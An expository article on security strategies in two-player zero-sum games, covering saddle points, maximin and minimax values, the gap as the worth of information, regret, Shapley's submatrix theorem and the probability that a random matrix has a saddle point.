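# Security strategies in two-player zero-sum games without a saddle point

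## What is a simultaneous-move zero-sum game, and what would it mean to solve one?

A two-player zero-sum game is a mathematical model of a contest in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Chess and two-person poker are examples. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, began with such contests. In some of them, the players choose at the same moment and no pair of definite choices is stable, because at least one player would have done better with a different choice. A player can still use a security strategy, a choice whose worst possible outcome is at least as good as the worst outcome of any other choice. How useful that is depends on what one wants from a solution.

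### The payoff matrix

The simplest simultaneous-move zero-sum game has a row player and a column player, each with a finite list of actions. A table of numbers, called the payoff matrix, has a row for each of the row player's actions and a column for each of the column player's. Each player picks an action, and the number where the chosen row and column cross is the amount the column player pays the row player. The row player wants that number to be high, and the column player wants it to be low. A negative number means the row player pays. One table is enough for both players because the column player's payoff is always the row player's with the sign reversed.

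A game is simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Two people who seal their choices in envelopes a week apart are still playing a simultaneous game, as long as neither opens the other's envelope before choosing. Both players know the whole payoff matrix, and game theorists usually also assume that this is common knowledge, meaning that each player knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

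The numbers can be sums of money, but game theorists more often read them as utilities, which measure how much a player prefers one outcome to another. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen stress in *Philosophy of Game Theory* that these numbers should already include everything that might sway a player's choice, apart from beliefs, and that one person's utilities are not comparable with another's. So "zero-sum" means that the players' preferences run in exactly opposite directions on a suitable scale, not that the loser suffers as much as the winner enjoys. Only the order of the numbers matters while players choose definite actions, but their size matters too once chance is involved, because players then have to compare averages.

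A definite choice is a pure strategy. In a game with one move, that is a single action. In a longer game it is a complete plan, which fixes in advance what the player will do in every situation that could arise. A card game in Raghavan's survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* illustrates how a game of several moves becomes a matrix. The row player secretly picks one of three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3. The column player guesses, hears "high", "low" or "correct" after each guess, and finally pays the row player one unit for every guess made. The row player has three pure strategies. The column player, leaving out obviously bad plans, has five, each of which amounts to an order of guessing:

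| Card picked | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, then the right card | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The plans in the column headings already include all the guessing and signalling, so each player makes only one choice. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, made this reduction in full generality, and *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (Myerson, 1999) explains why it matters. Players can each settle on a full plan before the game begins, so they choose their plans without knowing each other's, even in a game like poker where they move in turn. Simultaneous-move games are therefore much more general than they look, although Raghavan notes that the reduction can lose some information about the original game.

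### Best responses and saddle points

In the following game, each player has three pure strategies. The last column shows the lowest number in each row, and the last row shows the highest number in each column.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 | 7 | −1 |
| **Highest in column** | 5 | 2 | 7 | |

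A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. Against Left, the row player's best response is Top, which wins 5. Against Top, the column player's best response is Right, which loses nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Top and Left are not an equilibrium because the column player would rather switch to Right. The row player would then switch to Bottom to win 7, the column player would switch back to Left to win 1, and the row player would return to Top. The players could cycle through the four cells of the table this way forever.

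Middle and Centre are the only pair of pure strategies in the table where neither player can gain by switching alone. The row player can get 1, 2 or 0 against Centre, so Middle is best. The column player loses 4, 2 or 6 against Middle, so Centre is best.

A Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also called a saddle point. In a matrix, it is an entry that is lowest in its row and highest in its column, just as the seat of a saddle is the lowest point from front to back and the highest from side to side. A matrix has a saddle point exactly when its largest row minimum equals its smallest column maximum. In the table, which lists the row minima and column maxima, both values are 2. When the two values are equal, the entry where that row and column cross is a saddle point, because it cannot be below the row's minimum or above the column's maximum and so must equal both.

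A matrix may have several saddle points, but they all have the same value. If *s* and *t* are the values of two saddle points, the entry in the row of *s* and the column of *t* is at least *s*, because *s* is the minimum of its row, and at most *t*, because *t* is the maximum of its column. So *s* is no greater than *t*. The same argument with *s* and *t* swapped shows that *t* is no greater than *s*, so the two are equal.

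### What a solution is for

Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe solving a game as determining its possible outcomes under certain assumptions about the players. A solution concept is a general rule for doing so, and Nash equilibrium is the best known. People want different things from such a rule. A player wants advice on what to do, while an outside economist wants a prediction of what the players will do. Someone deciding whether to enter the game, or what to charge others to enter, wants a numerical value for it. In the game above, the saddle point seems to supply all three: advice to play Middle, a prediction that the column player will choose Centre, and a value of 2 to the row player.

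That agreement can easily fail. Suppose the row player has good reason to think that this opponent always plays Left. The best advice is then to play Top, for 5, although the game's value computed from the matrix is still 2. A player who ignores the evidence and plays Middle gets 4, which is more than 2 but less than the 5 from Top.

Rationality alone does not produce the prediction either, even when it is common knowledge. The row player might choose Top in the belief that the column player will choose Left. The column player might choose Left expecting Bottom, the row player might choose Bottom expecting Right, and the column player might choose Right expecting Top. Each choice is a best response to a belief about the opponent, who is in turn believed to be choosing a best response. So two rational players who both know the matrix could end up in any of its four cells. The Encyclopedia.com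 entry *Game Theory* notes that even a game with a unique equilibrium may leave rational players free to choose other strategies. This reasoning does not require the players' beliefs to be consistent with each other. Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, add the requirement that the beliefs derive from a single shared starting assessment, called a common prior. The only payoff a rational player of a two-player zero-sum game can then expect is the game's value.

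Myerson offers a more modest defence of using equilibrium to predict behaviour. If a forecast of what everyone will do is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player could do better by departing from it, so the forecast can be right only if someone makes a mistake. This argument rules out many forecasts, but it doesn't show that any of the remaining ones will come true.

Even when a game's value is undisputed, its solution can fail as advice on how to play. In matching pennies, each of two players shows a coin, and the row player wins a penny if the faces match and loses a penny if they differ. In the game's only equilibrium, both players toss their coins fairly, and each averages zero. But against an opponent who tosses fairly, a player also averages zero by always showing heads or always showing tails. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen consider this a serious difficulty, because it leaves unclear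 why a player should bother to toss. Any reason to do so must go beyond the fact that tossing is a best response, since showing heads or tails is one too.

*When all is said and done, how should you play* (Aumann and Dreze, 2005) goes further and argues that equilibrium theories in general establish neither how players should play nor what payoff they should expect. It makes an exception for two-player zero-sum games, where von Neumann's theory establishes both.

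### From Borel to Nash

In a series of notes between 1921 and 1927, the French mathematician Émile Borel asked whether there is "a method of play that is better than all others" when players may choose their actions at random. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces how his views changed. Borel studied symmetric games and looked for a way of mixing actions that kept a player's chance of winning at one half whatever the opponent did. He found one for three actions in 1921 and for five in 1923, but he expected the search to fail for larger numbers. By 1926 he still had no argument either way and left the question open.

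Von Neumann settled the question in work he presented in Göttingen in December 1926 and published in 1928. He imagined, against the rules, that the column player could see the row player's choice. The row player should then pick the row whose lowest entry is highest, which guarantees at least that amount. The column player can choose a column by the same reasoning to limit their loss. Where the two amounts are equal, von Neumann took that amount to be the result of the game. Where they differ, he let the players use mixed strategies, in which a player chooses an action at random with probabilities they set. He proved that the averages the two can guarantee are then always equal, which is the minimax theorem. In 1953, Econometrica printed translations of three of Borel's notes, with an introduction by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet that presented Borel as the initiator of the theory. Von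 Neumann replied that he had felt there was "nothing worth publishing" before the theorem was proved.

The idea of a guarantee thus came before the idea of an equilibrium. Myerson observes that von Neumann stated his theorem as an equality between what each player can secure regardless of the opponent, rather than as a fact about two strategies that are best against each other. The saddle point does appear in the 1928 paper, but Kjeldsen reads it as a tool that von Neumann used to prove the equality. Myerson also finds a tension in judging a strategy by the opponent's best reply to it, because this treats the opponent as having seen the strategy, and von Neumann had just argued that players choose without seeing each other's choices. He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern later built *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) on the two-player zero-sum case, and they handled games with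 more players by asking what coalitions would do.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, started instead from mutual best responses. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is the best against the others' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has such a point if players may randomise, whether or not the game is zero-sum. He remarked that this result and von Neumann's theorem are equivalent for two-player zero-sum games. In other games they differ, because an opponent whose interests are not exactly opposed to yours has no reason to do whatever hurts you most, and the amounts that the players can guarantee need not add up to any particular total. The economist Augustin Cournot had used mutual best responses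 to analyse competing firms in 1838, but in Myerson's judgement he never saw this as a general method.

So in a zero-sum game a guarantee and an equilibrium are two routes to the same place, provided that the players can get there. In the game with Middle and Centre they could do so with definite choices. Here is a smaller game, which will be the running example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
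| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

The row player would like the 3 and the column player would like the −1. We can look for a saddle point by writing each row's lowest number beside it and each column's highest number under it.

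## What is a security strategy, and what does it guarantee?

| | Left | Right | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Highest in column** | 3 | 1 | |

The highest of the row minima is 0 and the lowest of the column maxima is 1. These differ, so the matrix has no saddle point. But whatever the other player does, the row player can guarantee a payment of at least 0 by choosing Top, and the column player can guarantee a payment of at most 1 by choosing Right. Top and Right are the players' security strategies.

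### How each player finds one

The row player's security strategy is also called a maximin strategy, because it maximises the row minimum. The lowest payoff in the chosen row is the lower value of the game, which is the most the row player can guarantee.

The column player's security strategy, called a minimax strategy, is to choose a column whose largest entry is as small as possible. That entry is the upper value, the lowest limit the column player can guarantee on the row player's payoff.

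If *a*(*i*, *j*) is the number in row *i* and column *j*, the two values are:

lower value = maxᵢ minⱼ *a*(*i*, *j*)

upper value = minⱼ maxᵢ *a*(*i*, *j*)

The lower value is the largest of the row minimums. In the example, it is max(min(3, 0), min(−1, 1)) = max(0, −1) = 0. The upper value is the smallest of the column maximums, which is min(max(3, −1), max(0, 1)) = min(3, 1) = 1.

The column player's formula looks different only because the matrix lists the row player's gains. The column player's own payoffs are −3 or 1 from Left and 0 or −1 from Right. The worst cases are −3 and −1, so maximising the worst case also leads the column player to pick Right, which guarantees a payoff of at least −1, or a loss of at most 1. Rubinstein (2005) proves in *Zero Sum Games* that the two procedures agree in every zero-sum game, because reversing all the signs in a list turns its highest number into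 its lowest.

A player can have several security strategies. *Deterministic Strategies* (LaValle, 2020) gives a game in which two of the row player's choices limit the loss to 2. The row player pays in LaValle's convention, so the row player's guarantee there is the upper value. The definition does not rank such choices, even when one is better. For a row player who receives the payoffs, the rows (0, 5) and (0, 1) both have a minimum of 0 and can both be security strategies, though the first is never worse and is sometimes better.

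A player may well do better than the guaranteed result. For example, the row player receives 3 from playing Top if the column player chooses Left. When both players use their security strategies, the payment is 0. This is exactly what the row player was guaranteed, but it is better than the column player's guarantee of paying no more than 1.

### Why the lower value never exceeds the upper value

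Let *r* be a security strategy for the row player and *c* one for the column player, so that *a*(*r*, *c*) is the payment when they meet. Then

lower value = minⱼ *a*(*r*, *j*) ≤ *a*(*r*, *c*) ≤ maxᵢ *a*(*i*, *c*) = upper value.

The payment *a*(*r*, *c*) is in row *r*, so it is at least that row's minimum. It is also in column *c*, so it is at most that column's maximum. In the running example, these inequalities are 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 1.

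LaValle gives this proof and adds that the result always lies between the two values if the players are rational. That is true only if rational players always choose security strategies. In the running example, each of the four choices is a best response to something the opponent might do, so two rational players who guess wrong about each other could end up with a payment of 3 or −1, both outside the range from 0 to 1. Each player can still enforce one end of the range alone, since Top keeps the payment from falling below 0 and Right keeps it from rising above 1.

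When both players use security strategies, the payment can be at either end of the range or inside it. The second and third games in this table come from *Zero-Sum Games*, lecture notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara.

| Game | Lower value | Upper value | Payment if both use security strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (3, 0) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rows (3, 0) and (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
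| Rows (3, 0) and (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 1 | −1 or 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | −1 | 1 | −1, 0 or 1 |

In the last two games, every pure strategy has the same worst case, a loss of 1, so every pure strategy is a security strategy. The guarantee is correct but does not help a player choose among them.

### The gap as the worth of information

The gap is the upper value minus the lower value. It is how much more the row player gets when they see the column player's choice before choosing than when the column player sees theirs. *Zero-Sum Games* treats the formulas, read from left to right, as descriptions of the order of play. In "max min", the row player commits to a row first, and the column player sees it and picks the lowest number in it. In "min max", the column player commits to a column first, and the row player sees it and picks the highest number in it.

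Suppose the row player in the running example must move first and the column player sees the move. The column player would answer Top with Right, giving the row player 0, and Bottom with Left, giving the row player −1. The row player therefore chooses Top and gets 0, the lower value. Now suppose the column player must move first and the row player sees the move. The row player would answer Left with Top and get 3, and answer Right with Bottom and get 1. The column player therefore chooses Right, and the row player gets 1, the upper value. The row player gets 1 more by moving second than by moving first.

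Moving second never hurts the row player in a zero-sum game, because a player who sees the opponent's choice can ignore it and play the security strategy. This also shows that the upper value is at least as large as the lower value.

The figures of 0 and 1 assume that the first mover plays well. A column player who doesn't realise that the row player can see their choice might choose Left and lose 3, and a row player who makes the same mistake might choose Bottom and lose 1. So the upper value is the least that the row player receives when they see the column player's choice and answer it well, and the lower value is the most that they receive when the column player sees their choice and answers it well. The row player therefore gains at least the gap between the two values by seeing rather than being seen, and gains exactly the gap when the first mover plays a security strategy in both cases.

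The same reasoning covers games with several stages. According to *Computing a saddle point*, a security plan for the first player is a valid solution if the players take turns, because the second player only has to find the best reply to that plan.

In the simultaneous game, the row player who picks Top is preparing for an opponent who has seen that choice, and the column player who picks Right is doing the same. These pessimistic assumptions cannot both be right, since at most one player could have moved second. The gap is the difference between the row player's payoffs under the two assumptions.

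In the game with rows (3, 0) and (2, 1), the order of moves does not change the row player's payoff. The row player gets 1 by moving first and choosing Bottom, and also gets 1 by moving second, because the column player will choose Right. In *Saddle points* (2020), LaValle describes this as being able to swap the max and the min without changing the result. When this is possible, the pair of security strategies is also a Nash equilibrium.

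### Regret

After the game, a player can also calculate regret, which is how much better they could have done with a best response to the opponent's actual choice. For the row player, regret is the highest number in the column the opponent chose, minus the payment received. For the column player, it is the payment made, minus the lowest number in the row the opponent chose. Regret is never negative, and it is zero if the player's choice was a best response.

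When Top meets Right in the running example, the payment is 0. The row player could have received 1 by playing Bottom against Right, so the row player's regret is 1. The column player could not have paid less than 0 against Top, so the column player's regret is 0. The two regrets add up to 1, which equals the gap.

LaValle (2020), in *Regret*, states without proof that this always happens when both players use security strategies. The proof is short. The highest number in the column player's security column is the upper value, and the lowest number in the row player's security row is the lower value. So:

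row player's regret = upper value − payment

column player's regret = payment − lower value

Adding the two lines cancels the payment and leaves the upper value minus the lower value, so the payment only determines how this gap is split between the players' regrets. In the running example, the row player has all the regret. In the game with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), the security strategies Bottom and Right give a payment of 2, and the column player has all the regret, since choosing Left would have reduced the payment to 1. When two players of rock, paper, scissors both show rock, each could have won 1 by showing paper, so each has a regret of 1 and the total equals the gap of 2.

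The same calculation can be done for any pair of choices, with the highest number in the chosen column in place of the upper value and the lowest number in the chosen row in place of the lower value. These are the results for the running example:

| Choices | Payment | Row player's regret | Column player's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
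| Bottom, Left | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom, Right | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In every zero-sum game, the players' total regret is at least the gap between the upper and lower values, because every column's highest number is at least the upper value and every row's lowest number is at most the lower value. The total equals the gap when both players use security strategies and is larger otherwise. So in a game with a gap, at least one player will have some regret whatever pure strategies the two choose.

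LaValle calls the sum the total regret and speaks of keeping both players satisfied. The sum is better read as arithmetic on the matrix, because if the numbers are utilities, one player's regret of 1 isn't comparable with the other's, and neither player is trying to make the total small. The individual regrets matter more if the game is repeated. LaValle notes that the player with regret would then want to switch in the hope of tricking the other. In the running example, the row player would be tempted to try Bottom, which wins 1 if the column player stays with Right and loses 1 if the column player anticipates this and switches to Left.

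### What a player needs to know

The row player can find a security strategy knowing only their own payoffs and the opponent's list of actions. In a zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs also determine the opponent's, but the method doesn't use that fact. Top would guarantee the row player 0 whatever the column player's payoffs were. *Strictly Competitive Games* has a related result for games in which the two players rank all outcomes in opposite orders. Each player can tell from their own payoffs alone whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium, by checking whether their own maximin and minimax are equal.

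The guarantee holds only if the list of the column player's actions is complete. Suppose the column player has a third action, which the row player has overlooked, and it pays the row player −2 against Top and 0 against Bottom. Including this action lowers the worst case for Top from 0 to −2, while the worst case for Bottom is still −1. The security strategy is therefore Bottom, and the row player can guarantee only −1.

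A security strategy's guarantee also depends on the player being able to carry it out. Rubinstein sets an exercise in which the first player states a 20-digit number and the second player wins by repeating it correctly. In the model, the second player can always win by repeating whatever number the first player states. Rubinstein asks students which player they would rather be and what the model leaves out. The obvious omission is limited memory, since a second player who can't remember the digits can't carry out the winning strategy.

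A security strategy doesn't require any belief about the opponent's choice. *Zero-Sum Games* recommends worst-case reasoning when a player has no reliable forecast. Someone who trusts a 50% forecast of rain can work out the average result of carrying an umbrella. Without a forecast, they can still compare the worst results of taking it and leaving it. LaValle treats the opponent like the weather, as a source of events with no known probabilities.

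Rubinstein offers two interpretations of this reasoning. In the first, the player makes decisions by always assuming the worst and trying to limit the damage. In the second, the player reasons strategically and expects the opponent to respond optimally, even though the two move at the same time. The first interpretation avoids the difficulty Myerson raised about treating the opponent as having seen the player's choice. It also doesn't predict the opponent's move, because the worst case for Top is Right and the worst case for Bottom is Left, so the row player compares the two rows using a different column for each.

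A pure security strategy may even be a poor choice whatever the player believes about the opponent. In a game with rows (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the third row is the only pure security strategy, because it guarantees 1 and the others guarantee 0. Suppose the row player thinks the column player will choose Left with probability *q*. The first row then gives 3*q* on average and the second gives 3(1 − *q*). For any *q*, at least one of these is 1.5 or more, which is better than the 1 from the third row. So a player who has a definite belief about the opponent and wants the highest average payoff would never choose the third row.

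### Ranking and existence

Pure security strategies depend only on how the outcomes rank, because finding the highest or lowest number in a list requires only comparisons. Replacing 3, 1, 0 and −1 in the running example with 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives the rows (4, 2) and (1, 3). The row minima are then 2 and 1 and the column maxima are 4 and 3, so the security strategies are still Top and Right. Rubinstein accordingly begins with preferences alone, and calls a game strictly competitive if the players' preferences are exactly opposed. Whether there is a gap also depends only on the ranking, but the sizes of the gap and the regrets depend on the numbers. If the payoff of 1 in the original matrix were 2, the ranking would be the same but the gap would be 2 instead of 1.

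Raising some of the row player's payoffs cannot reduce the lower value, because no row minimum falls. Removing one of the row player's actions cannot increase it, because there are fewer row minima to choose from. Both facts hold in any game, zero-sum or not. Rubinstein asks students to prove similar results about equilibrium payoffs in strictly competitive games, and to find examples outside that class where they fail. Outside that class, a player's equilibrium payoff can fall when their payoffs rise, but the amount they can guarantee never does.

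Every finite game has a security strategy for each player. Each row has finitely many numbers, so it has a lowest one, and there are finitely many rows, so there is a highest among these lowest numbers. A row with that number is a security strategy for the row player. A player with infinitely many actions may have no security strategy. For example, if the row player can name any number below 1 and receives that number, a slightly higher number is always available. *Strictly Competitive Games* notes that a finite zero-sum game always has security strategies but may have no Nash equilibrium when players are limited to pure strategies.

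## Why can a saddle point in pure strategies be missing, and how often is it?

The running example has no saddle point because each player's best answer gives the other a reason to move.

### Best responses that go in circles

Start at Top and Left, and let whichever player has a better reply switch to it.

| Current choices | Payment | Who switches | New payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 3 | Column player, to Right | 0 |
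| Top, Right | 0 | Row player, to Bottom | 1 |
| Bottom, Right | 1 | Column player, to Left | −1 |
| Bottom, Left | −1 | Row player, to Top | 3 |

After four switches, the players are back where they began. In the real game they choose only once, simultaneously, so they never go through this cycle. But its existence means that a prediction that names one definite choice for each player can be right only if someone makes a mistake.

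Matching pennies has a cycle of the same length. If both players show heads, the column player, who wants the faces to differ, switches to tails. The row player then switches to tails, the column player back to heads, and the row player back to heads. In rock, paper, scissors the cycle has six steps. If the row player shows rock and the column player paper, the row player switches to scissors, the column player to rock, the row player to paper, the column player to scissors, the row player to rock, and the column player back to paper. The cycle includes every pair of choices that has a winner. The three ties lie outside it, but from a tie either player would like to switch, which leads into the cycle.

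In a finite game with no saddle point, at least one player wants to switch at every cell. Since there are only finitely many cells, the switching must eventually return to a cell it has already visited, forming a cycle. A game with a saddle point can also have a cycle, as the four corners of the table do in the earlier game where Middle and Centre are the saddle point.

Cut the Knot's *The Minimax Theorem* draws these incentives as arrows. In each row an arrow points from the larger number to the smaller, and in each column from the smaller to the larger. A cell that both arrows point to is a saddle point. In the running example the four arrows form a cycle, so no cell is a saddle point.

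### The two-by-two rule

For two actions each, there is a simple test. Call the payments *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | *a* | *b* |
| **Bottom** | *c* | *d* |

The matrix has no saddle point exactly when both numbers on one diagonal are strictly greater than both numbers on the other.

Suppose *a* and *d* are both greater than *b* and *c*. The lowest number in the top row is *b*, but *d* is higher in the same column. The lowest number in the bottom row is *c*, but *a* is higher in the same column. So neither row has a saddle point. If *b* and *c* are the larger pair, the same argument works after swapping the columns.

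Suppose that there is no saddle point and that *b* ≤ *a* (otherwise, we can swap the columns). Then *b* is lowest in its row, so it cannot also be highest in its column, which means *d* > *b*. *d* is therefore highest in its column, so it cannot also be lowest in its row, which means *d* > *c*. By the same reasoning, *a* > *c*, and then *a* > *b*. So *a* and *d* are both greater than *b* and *c*.

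In the running example, 3 and 1 are both greater than 0 and −1. When *a* and *d* are the larger pair, as here, the lower value is the larger of *b* and *c*, and the upper value is the smaller of *a* and *d*. The gap is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and neither the 3 nor the −1 enters the calculation. Raising the −1 has no effect on the gap until that entry passes 0, after which the gap shrinks and disappears when the entry reaches 1. In the game with rows (3, 0) and (2, 1), the entry has been raised to 2, so there is a saddle point.

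### Larger matrices

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that a matrix has a saddle point if every one of its two-by-two submatrices has one. A submatrix is what remains after deleting some rows and columns. So any matrix without a saddle point, however large, contains a two-by-two submatrix without one. The result appears in Shapley (1963), *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, a RAND Corporation memorandum.

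*Saddle Point* (2021) gives a short proof for matrices whose numbers are all different. Suppose the matrix has no saddle point, and let *A* be the largest of the row minima.

1. *A* is not the highest number in its column, so let *B* be the highest number there.
2. Let *C* be the lowest number in *B*'s row. It is less than *A*, because *A* is the largest row minimum.
3. Let *D* be the number in *A*'s row and *C*'s column. It is greater than *A*, because *A* is the lowest number in its row.

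These four numbers form a two-by-two submatrix with *B* and *D* on one diagonal and *A* and *C* on the other. Both *B* and *D* are greater than *A*, which is greater than *C*, so the submatrix has no saddle point.

If numbers can repeat, *D* might equal *A*, and the argument fails. Shapley's proof avoids this by counting. It uses the value that the players can guarantee by randomising, but a slight variation works with any number *v* that is at least the lower value and less than the upper value. Every column then has a number above *v*, and every row has a number that is *v* or less. Let *J* be a column with the fewest numbers above *v*. Some row has a number above *v* in column *J* and a number of *v* or less in another column, *K*. Since *K* has at least as many numbers above *v* as *J* does, there is another row in which *K*'s number is above *v* and *J*'s is not. These two rows and two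 columns have numbers above *v* on one diagonal and numbers of *v* or less on the other.

We can try this on rock, paper, scissors with *v* = 0. Each column has exactly one number above 0, so we can take *J* to be the Rock column, where Paper wins 1. The Paper row has a 0 in the Paper column, so we take that column as *K*. Scissors wins 1 there and loses 1 against Rock. The submatrix has rows (1, 0) for Paper and (−1, 1) for Scissors, which is the running example with a 1 in place of the 3.

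The theorem is a slow test for saddle points. A 10 by 10 matrix has 2,025 two-by-two submatrices, and comparing the ten row minima with the ten column maxima is much quicker. The theorem is more useful as an explanation, because it shows that any matrix without a saddle point contains a two-by-two submatrix without one. This is special to zero-sum games. *More on discrete convexity* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2023) describes a game with three actions per player that isn't zero-sum and has no equilibrium in pure strategies, although every smaller game inside it has one.

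Boros, Gurvich and Makino proved a stronger version of Shapley's theorem. Any matrix larger than two by two that has no saddle point has a row or column whose deletion still leaves no saddle point. So we can always reduce such a game to a two-by-two game without a saddle point by removing one action at a time, if we choose the actions carefully. In rock-paper-scissors, if we remove Rock from the row player and Scissors from the column player, we get the two-by-two game above, which has no saddle point. If we remove Rock from both players, both should play Scissors, which is a saddle point.

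The converse of Shapley's theorem is false. A matrix can have a saddle point even if some of its two-by-two submatrices do not, because whether an entry is a saddle point depends only on its row and column. In the game with Middle and Centre, the corners form the rows (5, 0) and (−1, 7), which have no saddle point. *An Ordinal Minimax Theorem* (Brandt, Brill and Suksompong, 2014) gives a simpler example, matching pennies with a third action, "decline", and a payment of 0 if either player declines. Both players declining is a saddle point, since neither can gain by switching alone, but the matching pennies submatrix has none.

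Shapley looked for a similar theorem about larger submatrices. If no two numbers in the same row or column are equal, a matrix has a saddle point whenever every submatrix of some fixed size, at least two by two, has one. This can fail when there are ties. In the matrix with rows (1, 0, −1), (−2, 0, 2) and (2, −1, 3), deleting any one column leaves a matrix with a saddle point, but the full matrix has none, because its lower value is −1 and its upper value is 0.

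### How often a random matrix has one

Suppose that we fill a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns by drawing each number independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the bell curve. A. J. Goldman published the chance that the result has a saddle point in *The American Mathematical Monthly* in 1957. It is

*m*! *n*! / (*m* + *n* − 1)!

where *m*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *m*.

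If the entries come from a continuous distribution, the chance of a tie is zero. All saddle points of a matrix have the same value, so a matrix without ties has at most one saddle point. The chance that the matrix has a saddle point is therefore the sum, over all *mn* cells, of the chance that each cell is a saddle point.

Whether a cell is a saddle point depends on the *m* + *n* − 1 numbers in its row and column, including its own. These numbers are equally likely to be in any of their (*m* + *n* − 1)! possible orders. The cell is a saddle point if the other *m* − 1 numbers in its column are all below it and the other *n* − 1 numbers in its row are all above it. The numbers below can be ordered in (*m* − 1)! ways and the numbers above in (*n* − 1)! ways, so the chance for one cell is (*m* − 1)! (*n* − 1)! / (*m* + *n* − 1)!. Multiplying by *mn* gives Goldman's formula. The result depends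 only on the order of the numbers, so it is the same for every continuous distribution.

| Size of matrix | Chance of a saddle point |
|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 by 3 | 3/10 |
| 4 by 4 | 4/35, about 11% |
| 5 by 5 | 5/126, about 4% |
| 10 by 10 | about 1 in 9,200 |
| 2 by 10 | 2/11, about 18% |

We can check the first figure with the two-by-two rule. Four different numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, and the two largest share a diagonal in 8 of them, so a third of the matrices have no saddle point. For large square matrices, adding a row and a column cuts the chance of a saddle point to about a quarter. If one player has only two actions, the chance falls much more slowly and equals 2/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of the other player's actions.

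Simulations agree closely with the formula. *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints* reports that 19.97% of 10,000 random 4 by 3 matrices had a saddle point, where the formula gives 20%. Roberts, in *A new result in game theory*, found one in 1.46% of a million random 5 by 7 games, against a predicted 1.52%. This second difference is small, but larger than chance would usually produce in a million draws. Since the formula has a proof, I would attribute the difference to the simulation.

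Players therefore need to randomise in most random games beyond the smallest. Roberts's *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games* extends Goldman's formula to the number of actions each player mixes in equilibrium. The result applies to payoffs drawn from the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. In a 5 by 7 game, the chance that each player needs only one action is 1/66, and the most common number is three, with a chance of 30/66. In a 10 by 10 game, the average is about five.

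### Why real games are not random matrices

Goldman's formula assumes that the payoffs in different cells are independent. Payoffs in real games usually have a pattern, which can make a saddle point certain or impossible.

Suppose that each action has a fixed strength, and the row player receives the strength of their own action minus the strength of the column player's. Each player should then use their strongest action whatever the other does, so there is a saddle point even if each has a thousand actions. In a game of hide and seek, by contrast, the row player wins 1 for looking in the right place and 0 otherwise. This game never has a saddle point if there are at least two places, because a hider who is found would do better to move, and a seeker who misses would do better to look where the hider is.

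Symmetry also affects how often a saddle point is missing. In a symmetric zero-sum game the players have the same actions, and swapping their choices reverses the payment, so an action played against itself gives 0. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, observe that such a game has a saddle point in pure strategies unless it is a generalised rock, paper, scissors, in which every action loses to some other action. An action that never loses guarantees each player at least 0, so there is a saddle point where both players use it. If every action can lose, neither player can guarantee 0 with a pure strategy, so the lower value is below 0 and the upper value is above 0.

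If a coin toss decides which of any two different actions beats the other, each action has a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of beating all the others, where *n* is the number of actions. At most one action can do this, so the chance of a saddle point is *n*/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three actions each, this is 3/4, compared with 3/10 from Goldman's formula. With ten, it is about 1 in 51, compared with about 1 in 9,200, so symmetry alone makes a saddle point about 180 times as likely.

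Many actions also have a natural order, such as prices or positions on a line. Duersch and colleagues show that a finite symmetric zero-sum game always has a pure equilibrium if it is quasiconcave. This means roughly that, as a player moves along the ordered actions, the payoff against any given choice by the opponent rises to a single peak and then falls. Rock, paper, scissors is not quasiconcave under any ordering of its three actions.

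### Dominance

One action dominates another if it is at least as good against everything the opponent can do. In the game with rows Top (3, 0) and Bottom (2, 1), the column player loses less with Right than with Left in both rows, so we can delete Left. The row player then prefers Bottom, which gives 1, to Top, which gives 0, so (Bottom, Right) is the saddle point. Whenever repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves a single cell, that cell is a saddle point of the original game.

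If a two-by-two matrix has a saddle point, one of its rows or columns dominates the other. If *a* is the saddle point, then *b* is at least *a* and *c* is at most *a*. When *d* is at least *a*, both numbers in the right column are at least as high as both numbers in the left, so Left dominates Right. When *d* is at most *a*, Top dominates Bottom in the same way. Shapley extends this to larger matrices in which every two-by-two submatrix has a saddle point. Such a matrix always has a dominated row or column, and deleting it leaves a matrix with the same property. Repeated deletion therefore leads to a saddle point.

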